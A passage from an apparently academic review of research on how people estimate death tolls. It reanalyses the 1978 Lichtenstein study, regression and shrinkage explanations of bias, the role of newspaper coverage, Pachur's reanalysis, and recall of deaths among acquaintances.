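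Gigerenzer and Fiedler's proof does not explain what makes the correlation imperfect. One possible cause is loss of information in memory, which Fiedler and Thomas Armbruster proposed in 1994. This idea can be tested by splitting a category in two, which should raise the total estimate if people overestimate small numbers more than large ones. In one such experiment, people who had looked at a collection of shapes reported more triangles when they counted upward-pointing and downward-pointing ones separately.

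The 1978 death estimates fit the splitting effect poorly. Cancer, heart disease and stroke caused 73 percent of all deaths from disease. The car-death group's typical estimates for the three add up to 104 percent of its estimate for all diseases, as the effect predicts, but the electrocution group's add up to 72 percent. Leukemia and cancers of the breast, lung and digestive system caused 66 percent of cancer deaths, but the two groups' estimates for them add up to only 44 and 38 percent of their estimates for all cancer. The comparison is rough because geometric means do not add exactly, but there is no sign in the cancer figures that splitting the category inflated the total.

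### Plotting the estimates both ways

Hertwig and colleagues applied the two-way check to new data. They told 45 students in Berlin that about 850,000 people die in Germany in a typical year, then asked how many die of each of the 41 causes from the 1978 list. When the researchers plotted individual estimates against the true figures, they found primary bias. Their fitted curve gives an estimate of about 45 for a cause that kills 10 people and about 18,000 for one that kills 100,000.

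Plotting the true figures against the estimates reversed the apparent bias, although both curves describe the same answers. For an estimate of 10, the second curve gives a true figure of about 61, so the students seem to have underestimated rare causes. For an estimate of 100,000, it gives about 56,000, so they seem to have overestimated common ones.

The reversal is asymmetrical, however. At the rare end, the two curves are off by similar factors, 4.5 and 6. At the common end, the first curve is too low by a factor of 5.5, while the second is off by a factor of only 1.8. Hertwig and colleagues acknowledged that regression alone should have made the curves symmetrical. They suggested that people might avoid very high numbers or shrink their estimates. The word-frequency task in the 1978 study had already provided evidence against the first suggestion.

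Lichtenstein and colleagues published enough to work out the reverse slopes, though they did not plot their data that way. For the League of Women Voters, the judged and true ratios correlated at 0.75 and the ordinary slope was 0.70, so the reverse slope is 0.75² ÷ 0.70, or 0.80. The students' line had an intercept of 1.40 and predicted an answer of 1,002 for a true ratio of 102,000, so its slope was 0.57. With a correlation of 0.69, the reverse slope is 0.84. A tenfold rise in the true ratio therefore raised the students' typical answer less than fourfold, whereas a tenfold rise in their answer went with about a sevenfold rise in the true ratio.

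The bias reverses only weakly in the 1978 pairs, and even that depends on how the researchers calculated the ratios. They always divided the more common cause by the rarer one, so no true ratio fell below 1. Counting every pair in both directions (stroke against accidents as well as accidents against stroke) brings the reverse slopes to about 1.1 for the students and 0.95 for the League members, and the reversal almost disappears.

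The direct estimates of death tolls are too close together whichever way one runs the regression. On logarithmic scales, regressing typical estimates on actual tolls gives a slope of about 0.43 for the car-death group and 0.53 for the electrocution group. With correlations of 0.89 and 0.91, regressing actual tolls on estimates gives slopes of about 1.8 and 1.6. Causes that the car-death group put ten times apart were therefore about 65 times apart on average.

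### What averaging removes

These results differ from the German ones largely because of averaging. Hertwig and colleagues plotted individual answers, whereas the 1978 figures are typical answers for whole groups. Averaging over 39 people reduces the standard deviation of independent noise to about a sixth, and it clearly removed a lot of noise in 1978. In the car-death group, the median person's estimates correlated at 0.66 with the truth, while the group's typical estimates correlated at 0.89.

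Averaging people's estimates did not remove the flattening, because the ordinary regression slope for the averaged logarithms equals the average of the individual slopes. Those slopes would have averaged about 1 if each person had reported an accurate but noisy impression, but they averaged 0.43. Random error alone therefore cannot explain primary bias in the 1978 study, although it can explain why individual answers look biased in the opposite direction when the plot is reversed.

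Shrinkage can explain why the flattening survives averaging, since everyone moves their estimates toward the middle and averaging cannot cancel a shared movement. If people shrink by the best amount, each person's reverse slope (true values regressed on estimates) should be 1. Combining the median individual correlation with the average slope gives 0.66² ÷ 0.43, or about 1.0, for the car-death group and 0.77² ÷ 0.53, or about 1.1, for the electrocution group. These figures are approximate, because the median correlation and the average slope may not belong to the same person, but they suggest that typical participants compressed their estimates about as much as their uncertainty justified.

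Even if each person shrinks their estimate sensibly, the group's average will be badly flattened. In the example with *A* = *B*, each person is right to move halfway toward the mean, because each has only one noisy impression. Someone who could average the impressions of 39 people would have much better evidence and should move only a fortieth of the way. But the average of the 39 people's estimates is still moved halfway. If people's errors were independent, much of the apparent error in the group curves may therefore come from averaging estimates that were individually reasonable.

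The paired comparisons fit the shrinkage explanation less well. The median correlation between an individual's ratios and the true ones was 0.45 for students and 0.51 for League members, which gives individual reverse slopes of about 0.36 and 0.37. Including each ratio and its inverse raises these slopes to about 0.6, still well short of 1, so people's ratios varied much more than their knowledge warranted. The same population of students seemed to shrink their estimates appropriately for death tolls but too little for ratios, so it would be too generous to describe primary bias as just sound statistical shrinkage.

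### Random error and wrong choices

Noise in estimates can also make people misjudge which of two causes is more common. Suppose estimates for the more common cause average 5,000, with a standard deviation of 3,000, and estimates for the rarer one average 3,000, with a standard deviation of 4,000. If the estimates are independent and follow bell curves, the difference between them averages 2,000 and has a standard deviation of 5,000 (the square root of 3,000² + 4,000²). About 34 percent of people will then give the rarer cause the higher estimate.

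Hertwig and colleagues applied this calculation to their students' estimates to predict what proportion of people would choose wrongly on each of the 106 pairs from the 1978 study. The predicted and actual proportions correlated at 0.84. They concluded that unsystematic variance could explain a substantial part of the errors.

The calculation does not fully support that conclusion, because the formula uses people's average estimates rather than the true figures. Accidents killed 20,784 Germans a year and stroke killed 47,276, but the students' median estimates were 80,000 for accidents and 10,000 for stroke. From averages like these, the formula correctly predicts that most people will wrongly choose accidents, but their error comes from a false belief that many students shared. The correlation of 0.84 mainly shows that people's choices agree with their estimates.

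Random error around the true figures would never lead most people to the wrong answer. At worst, when two causes are almost equally common, about half would choose wrongly. Yet in Hertwig and colleagues' first two studies, which also covered cancers and infections, the majority chose the less common item in 199 of the 736 comparisons.

The formula also predicted too many errors on 82 of the 106 pairs. It treats a person's two estimates as independent, which the researchers admitted was a simplification. Someone who gives high numbers for everything increases the spread of both estimates without getting their order wrong, which probably explains some of the excess errors the formula predicted.

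### Bayesian reanalyses

The shrinkage rule is a simple case of Bayesian learning, in which people combine prior beliefs with new evidence and give more weight to whichever is more reliable. The mean *m* represents the prior belief. The economists Hakes and Viscusi (1997), in *Mortality Risk Perceptions*, used a model of this kind to reassess beliefs about causes of death. Their model allowed people to learn from the death rate in the whole population, the death rate at their own age, and the years of life lost to each cause, with distant years counting for less.

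They used a different standard from the 1978 study. Because information about death is incomplete and hard to obtain, they asked whether people learn rationally from what they have, not whether their answers match the official statistics. They concluded that people's learning was rational overall. They also found that measures of actual risk predicted beliefs about large risks much better than beliefs about small ones, and suggested that this was because people have more to gain from learning about large risks.

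If people have worse evidence about rare causes, they should shrink those estimates more, which would explain why the 1978 estimates follow a curve and not a straight line. On the car-death group's curve, the estimate rises by a factor of only 1.7 between causes that kill 10 people and causes that kill 100, but by a factor of 4.6 between 10,000 and 100,000. The curve may instead arise simply because nobody can guess fewer than zero deaths, so for a cause that kills one or two people, almost any large mistake will be too high.

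Other figures from 1978 give the idea only modest support. If people know more about common causes, they should compare them more accurately. With the true ratio held constant, the correlation between accuracy and the frequency of the rarer cause was only 0.24 for the students and 0.19 for the League members. Lichtenstein and colleagues found these correlations surprisingly low.

*Dead Reckoning* (Hakes and Viscusi, 2003), a later study of almost 500 people, again found that people overestimated small risks and underestimated large ones. Overestimation gave way to underestimation at about 1,500 deaths a year for the whole sample, but this crossover point and the accuracy of estimates varied between demographic groups. In the simplest shrinkage model, the crossover falls at *m*, the toll that a person takes to be typical, so people with different ideas of a typical toll should have different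 crossover points.

The two standards in the 1978 study may have worked by changing people's idea of the middle value, *m*. Leaving out smallpox, the geometric mean of the true tolls on the list was about 1,700. The car-death group's estimates had almost exactly the same mean, but the electrocution group's mean was only about 900. Anchoring and shrinkage could therefore be two parts of one process, in which the standard influences *m* and uncertainty determines how far people's estimates move toward it. No experiment in the 1978 study tested this, and the model can fit almost any switch point if researchers can choose *m* afterwards.

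### Flattening in other estimates

If flattening comes from uncertainty, it should also appear in estimates of things unrelated to death. Hertwig and colleagues cite many studies of ordinary frequency judgments that found it. Their students' estimates of risks were off by an average factor of about three, as were people's estimates of the populations of countries in another study.

Surveys about the make-up of society offer the closest parallel. *Bias and Ignorance in Demographic Perception* (Landy, Guay and Marghetis, 2017) cites a poll in which Americans put the share of the population that is lesbian, gay, bisexual or transgender at over 20 percent, when the true share seemed closer to 3 percent. Researchers had attributed such errors to fear of minorities, heavy media coverage or frequent personal contact, much as others had explained errors about death. But people also underestimate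 large groups, which fear does not explain.

Landy and colleagues proposed that people rescale proportions in the same way whatever the subject. The polling company YouGov explains that someone who has met very few Jewish people may reasonably suspect that this experience is unrepresentative, and so adjust their estimate of the group's share of the population toward 50 percent. In related research, people who were more uncertain about politics or about numbers rescaled their answers more, as shrinkage predicts. In *Muslims, Gays, and Vowels*, a summary of the 2017 paper for the Psychonomic Society, Weisberg reports that the data gave no evidence of any bias particular to the subject after accounting for the general model.

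In spring 2025 YouGov asked 3,906 Americans to estimate the size of five groups, including transgender people, gun owners and people with pets, and respondents again greatly overestimated the small ones. In *Quirks of Cognition Explain Why We Dramatically Overestimate the Size of Minority Groups*, Guay, Marghetis and colleagues (2025) likewise attribute errors about minorities to general features of how people estimate. Gigerenzer (2018) argues more broadly in *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics* that researchers are too quick to find biases and sometimes mistake random error for systematic error.

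These findings make it much less likely that primary bias needs an explanation specific to death, but they do not show that the same process flattens both kinds of estimate. People estimating a percentage can use 50 as an obvious middle, but they would have to find a middle for the number of deaths from a disease some other way.

The word and occupation tasks from 1978 provide a further test, since people should shrink their estimates less when they know more. The slopes fit this prediction, at 1.03 for words, 0.84 for occupations and 0.57 for students judging causes of death. But Lichtenstein and colleagues mention an earlier study, by John Carroll, in which people estimated word frequencies directly instead of comparing pairs. Carroll's participants seem to have known just as much, because their estimates correlated at 0.92 with the truth, against 0.90 in the 1978 study, yet their slope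 was only 0.58. The studies used mostly different words, but a gap this large suggests that flattening depends on how researchers ask the question as well as on how much people know.

### Why shrinkage cannot explain secondary bias

Shrinkage toward a single mean affects equally common causes of death in the same way, so tornadoes and lightning should receive almost the same average estimate. Any remaining difference would come from noise that averaging had not fully removed. That noise is independent across groups of respondents, so the residuals of two groups should be roughly uncorrelated.

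The students' and League members' residuals correlated at about 0.9 in both the paired comparisons and the direct estimates. The fitted curve accounts for about 85 percent of the variance in the logarithms of the car-death group's estimates, which leaves 15 percent for secondary bias and noise. The students' line for the paired comparisons accounts for only 48 percent of the variation in their typical ratios. Because their residuals match the League members' so closely, little of the remaining variation can be random.

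A more elaborate kind of shrinkage could in principle produce shared residuals. Hertwig and colleagues describe a model by Janellen Huttenlocher and others in which people move an uncertain estimate toward the average for its category. Someone unsure about ovarian cancer might move their estimate toward the average for diseases, and someone unsure about floods might move theirs toward the average for natural hazards. Since people share these categories, they would also share the resulting errors.

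Shrinkage toward category averages would produce errors opposite to those observed. In Germany, the average disease killed 4,835 people a year, the average type of accident 860 and the average natural hazard 25. Moving toward these averages would raise estimates for diseases relative to accidents and natural hazards. But in the 1978 study, accidents, tornadoes and floods had high residuals, while stroke, diabetes and heart disease had low ones. Category averages also can't explain the difference between estimates for tornadoes and lightning, because both are natural hazards.

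The shared errors must therefore already be in people's evidence. The model can include them if the evidence for each cause equals the true value, plus an error that everybody shares, plus personal noise. Shrinkage then reduces the shared error without removing it, so the original error was larger than the one in the published estimates. The car-death group's typical estimate for tornadoes was 5.4 times its estimate for lightning. If people had moved halfway toward the mean, as in the example with *A* = *B*, their impressions before shrinkage would have put tornado deaths at about 29 times lightning deaths.

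## Newspaper coverage and mistaken beliefs about causes of death

Newspaper coverage may cause some of the errors that people share about causes of death. Lichtenstein and colleagues looked for evidence of this in Experiment 4 of their 1978 study, and two of the team, Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic, added a second newspaper in 1979. Textbooks have since taught that news coverage distorts people's beliefs about how others die. Researchers have repeatedly shown that the coverage is lopsided, but they have much less evidence that people's estimates follow it.

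### The Oregon newspaper

Lichtenstein and colleagues checked 184 days of the *Register-Guard*, the daily paper in Eugene, Oregon, covering every other month of 1975. For each of the 41 causes of death, they counted the deaths the paper reported and measured the space it gave them. Nineteen causes never appeared, including diabetes, breast cancer, stomach cancer and tuberculosis, which together killed almost 170,000 Americans a year. Tornadoes killed only about 90 a year, but the paper reported 36 tornado deaths, possibly every one in the country on the days the researchers checked. The paper reported 278 deaths from homicide and 29 from suicide, although suicide was more common. Homicide also took up more space than all accidents and diseases combined.

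The researchers also asked 61 students how often they had heard through the media of people dying from each cause, and whether anyone they knew had died of it. Because a flood can kill many people at once while a stroke kills one, the researchers had 13 employees of a research institute estimate how many people die in a single fatal episode of each kind.

The number of deaths reported in the newspaper predicted secondary bias in the direct estimates better than any of the other measures. It correlated at 0.59 with the residuals of the car-death group and 0.56 with those of the electrocution group, so it accounted for about a third of the variance in each. Knowing a victim correlated at only 0.19 with each group's residuals. For example, fire and drowning each killed 7,380 Americans a year, but the newspaper reported twice as many deaths from fire, and both groups' estimates for fire were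 about twice their estimates for drowning.

Other causes fit badly. Botulism and the category of pregnancy, childbirth and abortion had some of the highest residuals, yet the newspaper reported no deaths from either. The correlations depend heavily on "all accidents" and motor vehicle accidents, which had the two highest news counts and, in both groups, the two highest residuals. These are hardly separate evidence, because the first category includes the second. Without them, the correlations fall to about 0.26 and 0.18, which could easily be due to chance with 38 causes left. This does not refute the link, because removing the best-fitting cases will weaken almost any pattern.

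The newspaper counts also did not reliably predict the errors in the paired comparisons of Experiment 1. The students' ratings of what they had heard in the media predicted those errors better. Those ratings cover television and magazines as well as one local paper, but they depend on the students' memories, so they are a less independent measure of coverage.

Participants did not base their estimates on newspaper coverage alone. Someone who did would have ranked diabetes, breast cancer and stomach cancer at the bottom with measles, but the participants' combined estimates placed all three above more than half of the other causes.

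### What the correlations of 0.89 and 0.85 measure

Combs and Slovic compared the Eugene paper with the *Standard-Times* of New Bedford, Massachusetts, on the opposite coast. Slovic and colleagues reported in *Facts vs. Fears* that the numbers of articles the two papers ran on each cause of death correlated at 0.98. Disease killed almost 100 times as many Americans as homicide, but the papers ran about three times as many articles on homicide as on disease, and the homicide articles were more than twice as long.

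Combs and Slovic's best-known figures are the correlations between the deaths reported in the papers and participants' estimates from the 1978 study. These were about 0.70. With true frequency held constant, they rose to 0.89 for the Eugene paper and 0.85 for the New Bedford one.

These are partial correlations. To calculate one, a researcher fits a line that predicts people's estimates from the true death tolls and another that predicts the news counts from the same tolls, then correlates the two sets of residuals. A value of 0.89 therefore does not mean that newspapers caused 89 percent of people's errors. The residuals for people's estimates are distances from the fitted line, not from the true death tolls, so they are not errors in the ordinary sense.

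This distinction is very important because the published correlations match those calculated from the raw numbers of deaths, not their logarithms. On that scale, the fitted line predicts an estimate of at least 4,100 deaths for every cause, however rare. People greatly overestimated deaths from tornadoes and botulism, but their estimates of 564 and 183 still fall far below the line. Homicide is almost exactly on it. The causes that made the 1978 study famous therefore contribute little to the correlation, or even count as underestimated relative to the line.

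The partial correlations depend heavily on one category, "all accidents." People estimated 88,879 accidental deaths, while the line predicts about 9,800, and this category accounts for roughly 70 percent of the squared residuals in the estimates. It also had by far the highest count in both newspapers. Leaving it out lowers the partial correlations from 0.89 and 0.85 to about 0.58 and 0.30, and they fall to about 0.1 if motor vehicle accidents are also left out.

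Even a strong correlation between newspaper coverage and mistaken beliefs would not show that newspapers mislead their readers. Slovic and colleagues acknowledged that readers might instead influence newspapers, since editors choose stories they think readers care about. Violent deaths might also seem newsworthy to editors and be memorable to readers for reasons unrelated to the coverage.

### Coverage then and now

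The evidence about coverage itself is much stronger. Combs and Slovic's data allow a comparison of seven categories that do not overlap: disease, accidents, homicide, suicide, tornadoes, floods and lightning. Disease caused 92 percent of these deaths but received 12 percent of the articles in Eugene and 16 percent in New Bedford. Homicide caused 1 percent of the deaths but received 38 and 41 percent of the articles.

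This sort of imbalance seems to be long-standing. In *Reporting on Risk*, Singer and Endreny compared American news stories about hazards from 1960 and 1984 and found essentially no relationship between the number of stories and the number of deaths. The attention each hazard received changed little over the 24 years. Singer and Endreny attributed the mismatch to the media's preference for covering accidents that kill five or more people at once.

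More recent researchers could search far more articles. *How News Coverage Distorts America's Leading Causes of Death*, from the Annenberg School for Communication, describes the work of Calvin Isch, a doctoral candidate who compared newspaper coverage of fourteen risks with monthly death counts. The articles ran from 1999 to 2020 and came from several major American publishers, according to the Media Bias Detector, a research site at the University of Pennsylvania. The articles covered sensational risks far more often than chronic illnesses.

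Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared what Americans died of in 2023 with the causes of death that the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and Fox News covered that year. Ara's *What do we die of?* (2025), a newspaper summary of the results, reported that heart disease caused 29 percent of deaths but received 4.1 percent of the *New York Times*'s coverage of causes of death. Terrorism caused less than 0.001 percent of deaths and received 18 percent of that coverage. Homicide caused less than 1 percent of deaths and received 52 percent of Fox News's coverage of causes of death.

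These percentages depend on what counts as coverage. Acisu (2025) explains in a methods note to the article that the team searched for keywords and kept stories in which they appeared more than once. A story could qualify without reporting a death, so one about the price of insulin counted toward diabetes. Stories about terrorism in foreign conflicts also counted, but the team compared coverage only with terrorism deaths in the United States. Including those stories exaggerates the gap between coverage and deaths for terrorism, particularly in 2023, the year of the Hamas attack on Israel. The general pattern is probably sound, since Acisu found similar shares across more than 200 American news sources, with somewhat more coverage of cancer and COVID-19 and slightly less of terrorism.

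None of these recent counts included people's estimates of death tolls. Readers' estimates might reflect the imbalance in coverage, or readers might understand that newspapers report unusual deaths because they are unusual.

### Pachur's reanalysis

Pachur tested whether people's judgments show the same imbalance as the coverage. A search for articles that had cited the 1978 study by April 2023 and an appeal to a mailing list of decision researchers produced 816 articles. The main analysis included only studies that used at least 20 of the original 41 causes and measured both judgments and media coverage. Only two studies qualified besides the original, and Pachur co-authored both: Hertwig and colleagues' 2005 study of 45 people in Germany, and Pachur and colleagues' 2012 study of 85 people in Switzerland.

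The three studies measured coverage in different ways. For the American data, Pachur mainly used the students' ratings of how often they had heard of each kind of death in the media. The German researchers had counted how often the name of each cause appeared in a large newspaper archive. The Swiss participants had recalled as many deaths as they could from news and entertainment, including films and novels.

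Pachur then classified the causes as dramatic or undramatic, using remarks in the 1978 and 1979 papers about which were "sensational", "violent" or "quiet". Pachur classed 22 causes as dramatic and 17 as undramatic, and left out suicide and pregnancy because neither paper described them in such terms. As a check, 250 Americans rated how dramatic they found each cause from 1 to 9. Their average ratings correlated at 0.70 with the classification.

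Pachur converted coverage, judgments and actual deaths to relative ranks to put them on the same scale. The relative rank of a cause is (*r* − 1)/(*N* − 1), where *r* is its position counting up from the least common and *N* is the number of causes. Tornadoes were the 10th least common of the 41 causes in the 1978 study, which gives a relative rank of 9/40, or 0.225. They came 16th in the participants' combined estimates, for a relative rank of 15/40, or 0.375. People therefore ranked tornadoes six places too high, a difference of 0.15 in relative rank.

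Ranks prevent a single huge number from dominating the analysis. The "all accidents" category, which had a large effect on the 1979 correlations, moves up by only four places.

For each data set, Pachur compared a statistical model in which drama affects the distortion with one in which it doesn't. Both models account for how common each cause really is. The table shows the resulting Bayes factors in favour of an effect of drama, using either the two classes or the average ratings.

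| Data | Coverage, by class | Coverage, by rating | Judgments, by class | Judgments, by rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1978 | 747 | 28,120 | 8.2 | 6.2 |
| Germany, 2005 | 1.9 | 62 | 0.217 | 0.138 |
| Switzerland, 2012 | 15,941 | 19,907 | 0.217 | 0.067 |
| All three together | 2,430 | 210,914 | 0.137 | 0.196 |

The media clearly overrepresented dramatic deaths. On a list of 41 causes, dramatic ones ranked about ten places higher in coverage than in the death statistics, relative to undramatic ones. People's judgments showed the expected difference only in the original American data, where the evidence for it was moderate. In the pooled data the difference was 1.3 places, and the data fit the hypothesis of no difference about seven times better than the hypothesis of a difference (Bayes factor 0.137).

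Pachur also tested directly whether causes with more coverage received higher estimates after accounting for their true frequency. The 1978 data showed this link, but the other two sets did not, and the pooled Bayes factor for a link was 0.17. Pachur calls this strong evidence against a link, although it is only moderate on the paper's own scale. The number of victims people could recall from their social circles predicted their judgments much better than coverage did.

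The Swiss results are especially hard to reconcile with a simple version of the availability heuristic, in which every example that comes to mind counts. A disproportionate number of the deaths those participants recalled from the media were dramatic, but they did not overestimate dramatic causes relative to others. Pachur suggests that people discount examples they know to be unrepresentative. That would explain the results, but they could also be explained if participants never used these examples when making their estimates.

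### How well the reanalysis holds up

Pachur's search also found eight American data sets with judgments but no measure of coverage. They came from five articles and had 17 to 462 participants each. Pachur analysed each set twice, once with the two classes and once with the drama ratings. Ten of the sixteen analyses gave moderate evidence against an effect of drama, and the other six were inconclusive. The failure to find the effect in Germany and Switzerland is therefore probably not peculiar to those countries.

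But pooling all eleven data sets weakens the case for no effect. Pachur acknowledges that the Bayes factors, 0.40 by class and 0.67 by rating, are inconclusive. The estimated difference between the two classes rises to about two places on a list of 41, and when Pachur used the ratings, the 95 percent interval for the effect lay entirely above zero. Individual studies can be too imprecise to detect a small effect that pooling them reveals. The evidence counts against a large effect of drama on people's rankings, but a small one remains quite possible.

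The small number of causes limits precision more than the number of participants does. In Pachur's analysis, each cause of death is one observation, so even a study of 10,000 people would have only 39 classified causes. In the three main data sets, the 95 percent interval for the difference between dramatic and undramatic causes runs from about one place in the unexpected direction to nearly four places in the expected direction.

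Pachur based part of the classification on the lists of sensational and quiet causes that Lichtenstein and colleagues had drawn from their own results. Using it to test the 1978 estimates is therefore partly circular and favours the original finding. The new drama ratings avoid this problem and still gave a Bayes factor of 6.2, so the 1978 pattern does not seem to be just a product of how the causes were classified.

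Counting cancers as dramatic could have worked against the original finding. Pachur classed leukemia, breast cancer, lung cancer and cancer as a whole as dramatic, although the Eugene paper had reported no deaths from breast cancer and only one from leukemia. People who find cancer dramatic may be thinking of suffering, whereas a tornado is dramatic because it is sudden and violent. In the combined 1978 estimates, however, leaving out the four cancers makes little difference. Dramatic causes ranked 1.6 places too high on average and undramatic ones 2.6 places too low, a gap of about 4.3 places, compared with 4.7 without the cancers. Nobody has published the same check for the German and Swiss data.

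The evidence of distorted coverage also depends partly on memory, because two of the three main measures came from participants' recollections of the media. These two measures produced the largest Bayes factors. When Pachur used the actual count of deaths in the Eugene paper, the Bayes factor by class fell from about 750 to 7.2, and the German newspaper archive gave only 1.9. With the drama ratings, these two counts gave 66 and 62, so the distortion is real, but the evidence from printed news alone is weaker than the main figure of 2,430 suggests.

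Ranks have the opposite weakness to raw numbers, because they can hide large errors. In the combined 1978 estimates, homicide was at 5,582 deaths, between suicide at 4,679 and stroke at 7,109. People could have raised their estimate for homicide by a quarter without changing its rank. "All accidents" was at the top of the list and would have kept its rank if the estimate had risen from 88,879 to ten million. Pachur argues that ranks are sensitive enough because they detected a difference in the 1978 data, but this only shows that they can detect a difference of that size. Logarithms would preserve more information, but zero has no logarithm, and some causes killed nobody in Germany or Switzerland.

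Group averages could also hide an effect. If heavy television viewers overestimated homicide and everyone else judged it accurately, the median might not show it. The individual answers from 1978 are no longer available, but the German and Swiss researchers analysed their own data by group and by individual and reached similar conclusions. However, those analyses compared general accounts of how people judge risks and did not compare heavy and light consumers of news.

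### Worry and priorities

Pachur limits the conclusion to judgments of frequency, and accepts that the media may influence how concerned people are, how risky an activity feels and which problems they want politicians to address. Research on these effects is mixed. One comparison found that differences between Americans' and Hungarians' perceptions of risk matched differences in their countries' news, but a study that followed changes over time found no link between coverage and perceived risk.

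Villar and Zamith (2011) found that people tended to see diseases and injuries as riskier, both to themselves and to society, when online news covered them more often. But coverage also correlated with worldwide deaths, so people and editors may both have been responding to real differences in danger. Participants consistently rated the risk to society higher than the risk to themselves.

Pachur concludes that more proportionate reporting would probably do little to correct people's perceptions of risk. This prediction is reasonable for estimates of death tolls, although none of the eleven data sets came from an experiment that changed what people read or watched. It is less reasonable for worry or political priorities, which Pachur did not measure. If a newspaper gave heart disease 29 percent of its coverage of death, its readers might keep the same estimates and still become convinced that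 heart disease deserved more public money.

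## Judging risks from deaths among people one knows

If news coverage did little to shape people's estimates of death tolls, they may have relied instead on availability by recall, which means judging a risk by the deaths they remember in their own social circle. These estimates can be wrong even when people remember the deaths correctly, because the people they know are a small and unrepresentative sample of the country.

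### Deaths in one's own age group

The economists Daniel Benjamin and William Dougan made an early version of this argument in 1997, in the reanalysis mentioned earlier that linked the 1978 judgments to deaths in the participants' own age group. According to Hertwig and colleagues, Benjamin and Dougan thought that paying attention to deaths in one's own surroundings was a sensible way to assess health and safety risks. In 2001, they published a follow-up with David Buschena on the same causes of death.

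Their argument makes some of the 1978 errors look more reasonable. A 20-year-old and most of her friends are much more likely to die in an accident than of a stroke. If she says that accidents kill more people, she is right about people her age, although the question was about the whole country.

But age does not explain why the League members made similar errors, or why people judged tornadoes so much deadlier than lightning, since both kill very few people of any age.

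Small samples alone would not mislead most people either. In Germany, stroke killed 47,276 people a year in the late 1990s and motor vehicle accidents killed 8,028. If someone knows of three people who died, drawn at random from all deaths from these two causes, the chance that at least two died in motor vehicle accidents is about 6 percent. Most people would misjudge which cause kills more only if their social circles were unrepresentative in the same direction, as students' circles are if they contain mostly young people.

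The Swiss study by Pachur and colleagues shows how large this distortion can be. The 85 students, who were 25 years old on average, recalled a mean of 1.92 deaths from motor vehicle accidents in their social circles and 0.87 from stroke. Stroke killed five times as many people in Switzerland as motor vehicle accidents did, but the students' median estimate was 500 deaths a year for each.

### Four possible mechanisms

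Hertwig and colleagues turned four accounts of how people judge risks into numerical predictions. For each pair of causes, they gave both causes a score and predicted that the share of people choosing cause A would be

score of A ÷ (score of A + score of B).

For availability by recall, a cause's score was the number of deaths from it that people could recall in their social circles. A separate group of 40 people supplied these numbers for the 1978 causes. If that group had recalled 30 deaths from one cause and 10 from another, the formula would predict that 75 percent of participants would choose the first.

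The researchers called the second mechanism fluency, meaning how easily a cause of death comes to mind. They assumed that people more easily recall causes whose names they have often come across, so they counted mentions in a large archive of German newspapers. The phrase "died from breast cancer", for example, appeared 3,302 times. In a later study they also measured how quickly each participant recognised the name of a disease.

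Under the third mechanism, regressed frequency, people keep a roughly accurate record of how common each risk is, but their estimates move toward the average. The researchers set this movement at 10 percent, based on an earlier study of students' estimates. Under the fourth, risk category, people know only the average for a whole category, such as diseases or natural hazards. They could compare lightning with ovarian cancer but would have to guess between two cancers.

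The researchers tested these predictions in two studies in Berlin. In the first, 110 students chose between causes of death from the 1978 list, between types of cancer or between infections. In the second, 80 students compared every possible pair of 24 cancers or 24 infections. For cancers and infections, students judged which disease had more new cases a year. Paying some students for correct answers made no difference, so carelessness was probably not the main source of error.

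Across 736 comparisons, the average error, which gives extra weight to large misses, was 19.8 percentage points for availability by recall, 20.5 for regressed frequency, 26.6 for fluency and 29.2 for risk category. The error for risk category was especially large because people could tell cancers and infections apart much better than chance.

Recall and regressed frequency do almost equally well on this measure, but they predict considerably different errors. Regressed frequency can never predict the 199 majority errors mentioned earlier, because moving two true values toward the same average leaves them in the right order. Recall predicted 162 of them, though it also predicted 74 majority errors that did not occur. Recall therefore identified the majority's choice in about 85 percent of comparisons, and regressed frequency in about 73 percent. Since their average errors were so similar,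 recall must have been far off on the exact percentages in some cases.

The version of regressed frequency that the researchers tested may have been too weak. The average toll for the 41 causes was about 40,700, because the list included huge categories such as all diseases. Moving lightning's toll of 7 a tenth of the way toward that average raises it to about 4,070, while homicide goes from 800 to about 4,790. The formula therefore predicts that only 54 percent of people would choose homicide over lightning as the more common cause, although participants generally chose correctly when one cause was at least ten times as common as the other. Moving the logarithms of the tolls toward their average instead would have avoided this problem.

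The mechanism that fitted most individuals best differed between cancers and infections. For each student in the second study, the researchers compared how well the mechanisms matched the student's judgments on pairs where their predictions differed. For cancers, recall was best for 22 of the 31 students they could classify and regressed frequency for only 2. For infections, regressed frequency was best for 17 of 26 and recall for 5. Hertwig and colleagues suggested that people switch between several strategies, for instance when they cannot recall anybody with the disease.

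### How recalled deaths compare with real ones

Hertwig and colleagues' participants also generally recalled more deaths from common causes than from rare ones, contrary to the 1978 assumption that people recall about as many of each. The number of deaths they recalled had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the true death rates. The correlation was 0.61 for cases of cancer and 0.43 for cases of infection.

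A weaker form of the 1978 assumption could still be true, because a high rank correlation shows only that people recall more deaths from more common causes, not that they recall them in proportion to the actual numbers. Heart disease killed 43 times as many people in Switzerland as motor vehicle accidents, but the Swiss students recalled slightly fewer deaths from it. Lung cancer killed 41 times as many people as homicide, but the students recalled less than twice as many deaths from it. People who relied on such memories would underestimate how much death tolls differ between causes, even without the shrinkage described earlier.

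The Swiss figures also help separate first-hand knowledge from media exposure. On average, the students recalled 80 homicides and 6 suicides from news and entertainment, but 0.20 homicides and 1.27 suicides among people they knew. Their median estimates were 50 deaths a year from homicide and 300 from suicide, which is the correct order and matches the deaths they recalled among people they knew. The comparison was easier than in the 1978 study, because suicide was 20 times as common as homicide in Switzerland but only 1.3 times as common in the United States. Floods are a clearer example. The students recalled an average of 126 flood deaths from the media and none from measles, but their median estimate was 15 for both.

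People may discount second-hand information more generally. Hecht, Pachur and Schulze (2024) found in *People Discount Digital Social Information in Social Sampling* that people gave less weight to online contacts than to offline ones when judging how common something was.

### Availability against affect

Deaths among friends and relatives are distressing as well as memorable, so a link between recalled deaths and estimates might reflect feelings rather than recall. Pachur and colleagues therefore compared availability by recall with the affect heuristic in two studies, measuring affect as dread. In the first study, 33 students in Basel rated 24 types of cancer on 12 characteristics associated with dread, such as whether the disease is certain to be fatal. In the second, the 85 students also answered a single question about how much dread each of the 41 causes aroused.

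Given two causes of death, availability by recall predicts that a person will choose the one from which they recall more deaths, and the affect heuristic predicts that they will choose the one they dread more. The researchers compared the heuristics on pairs where both made a prediction. In the second study, they asked some participants which cause carried the higher risk of dying, instead of which killed more people. To measure the value of a statistical life, they asked everyone to imagine that each cause killed one person a year and to say how much the government should spend to prevent that death. They inferred from these amounts which of two causes a person would choose. The table shows the percentage of choices that each heuristic predicted correctly. Where there were two measures of dread, it uses the better one.

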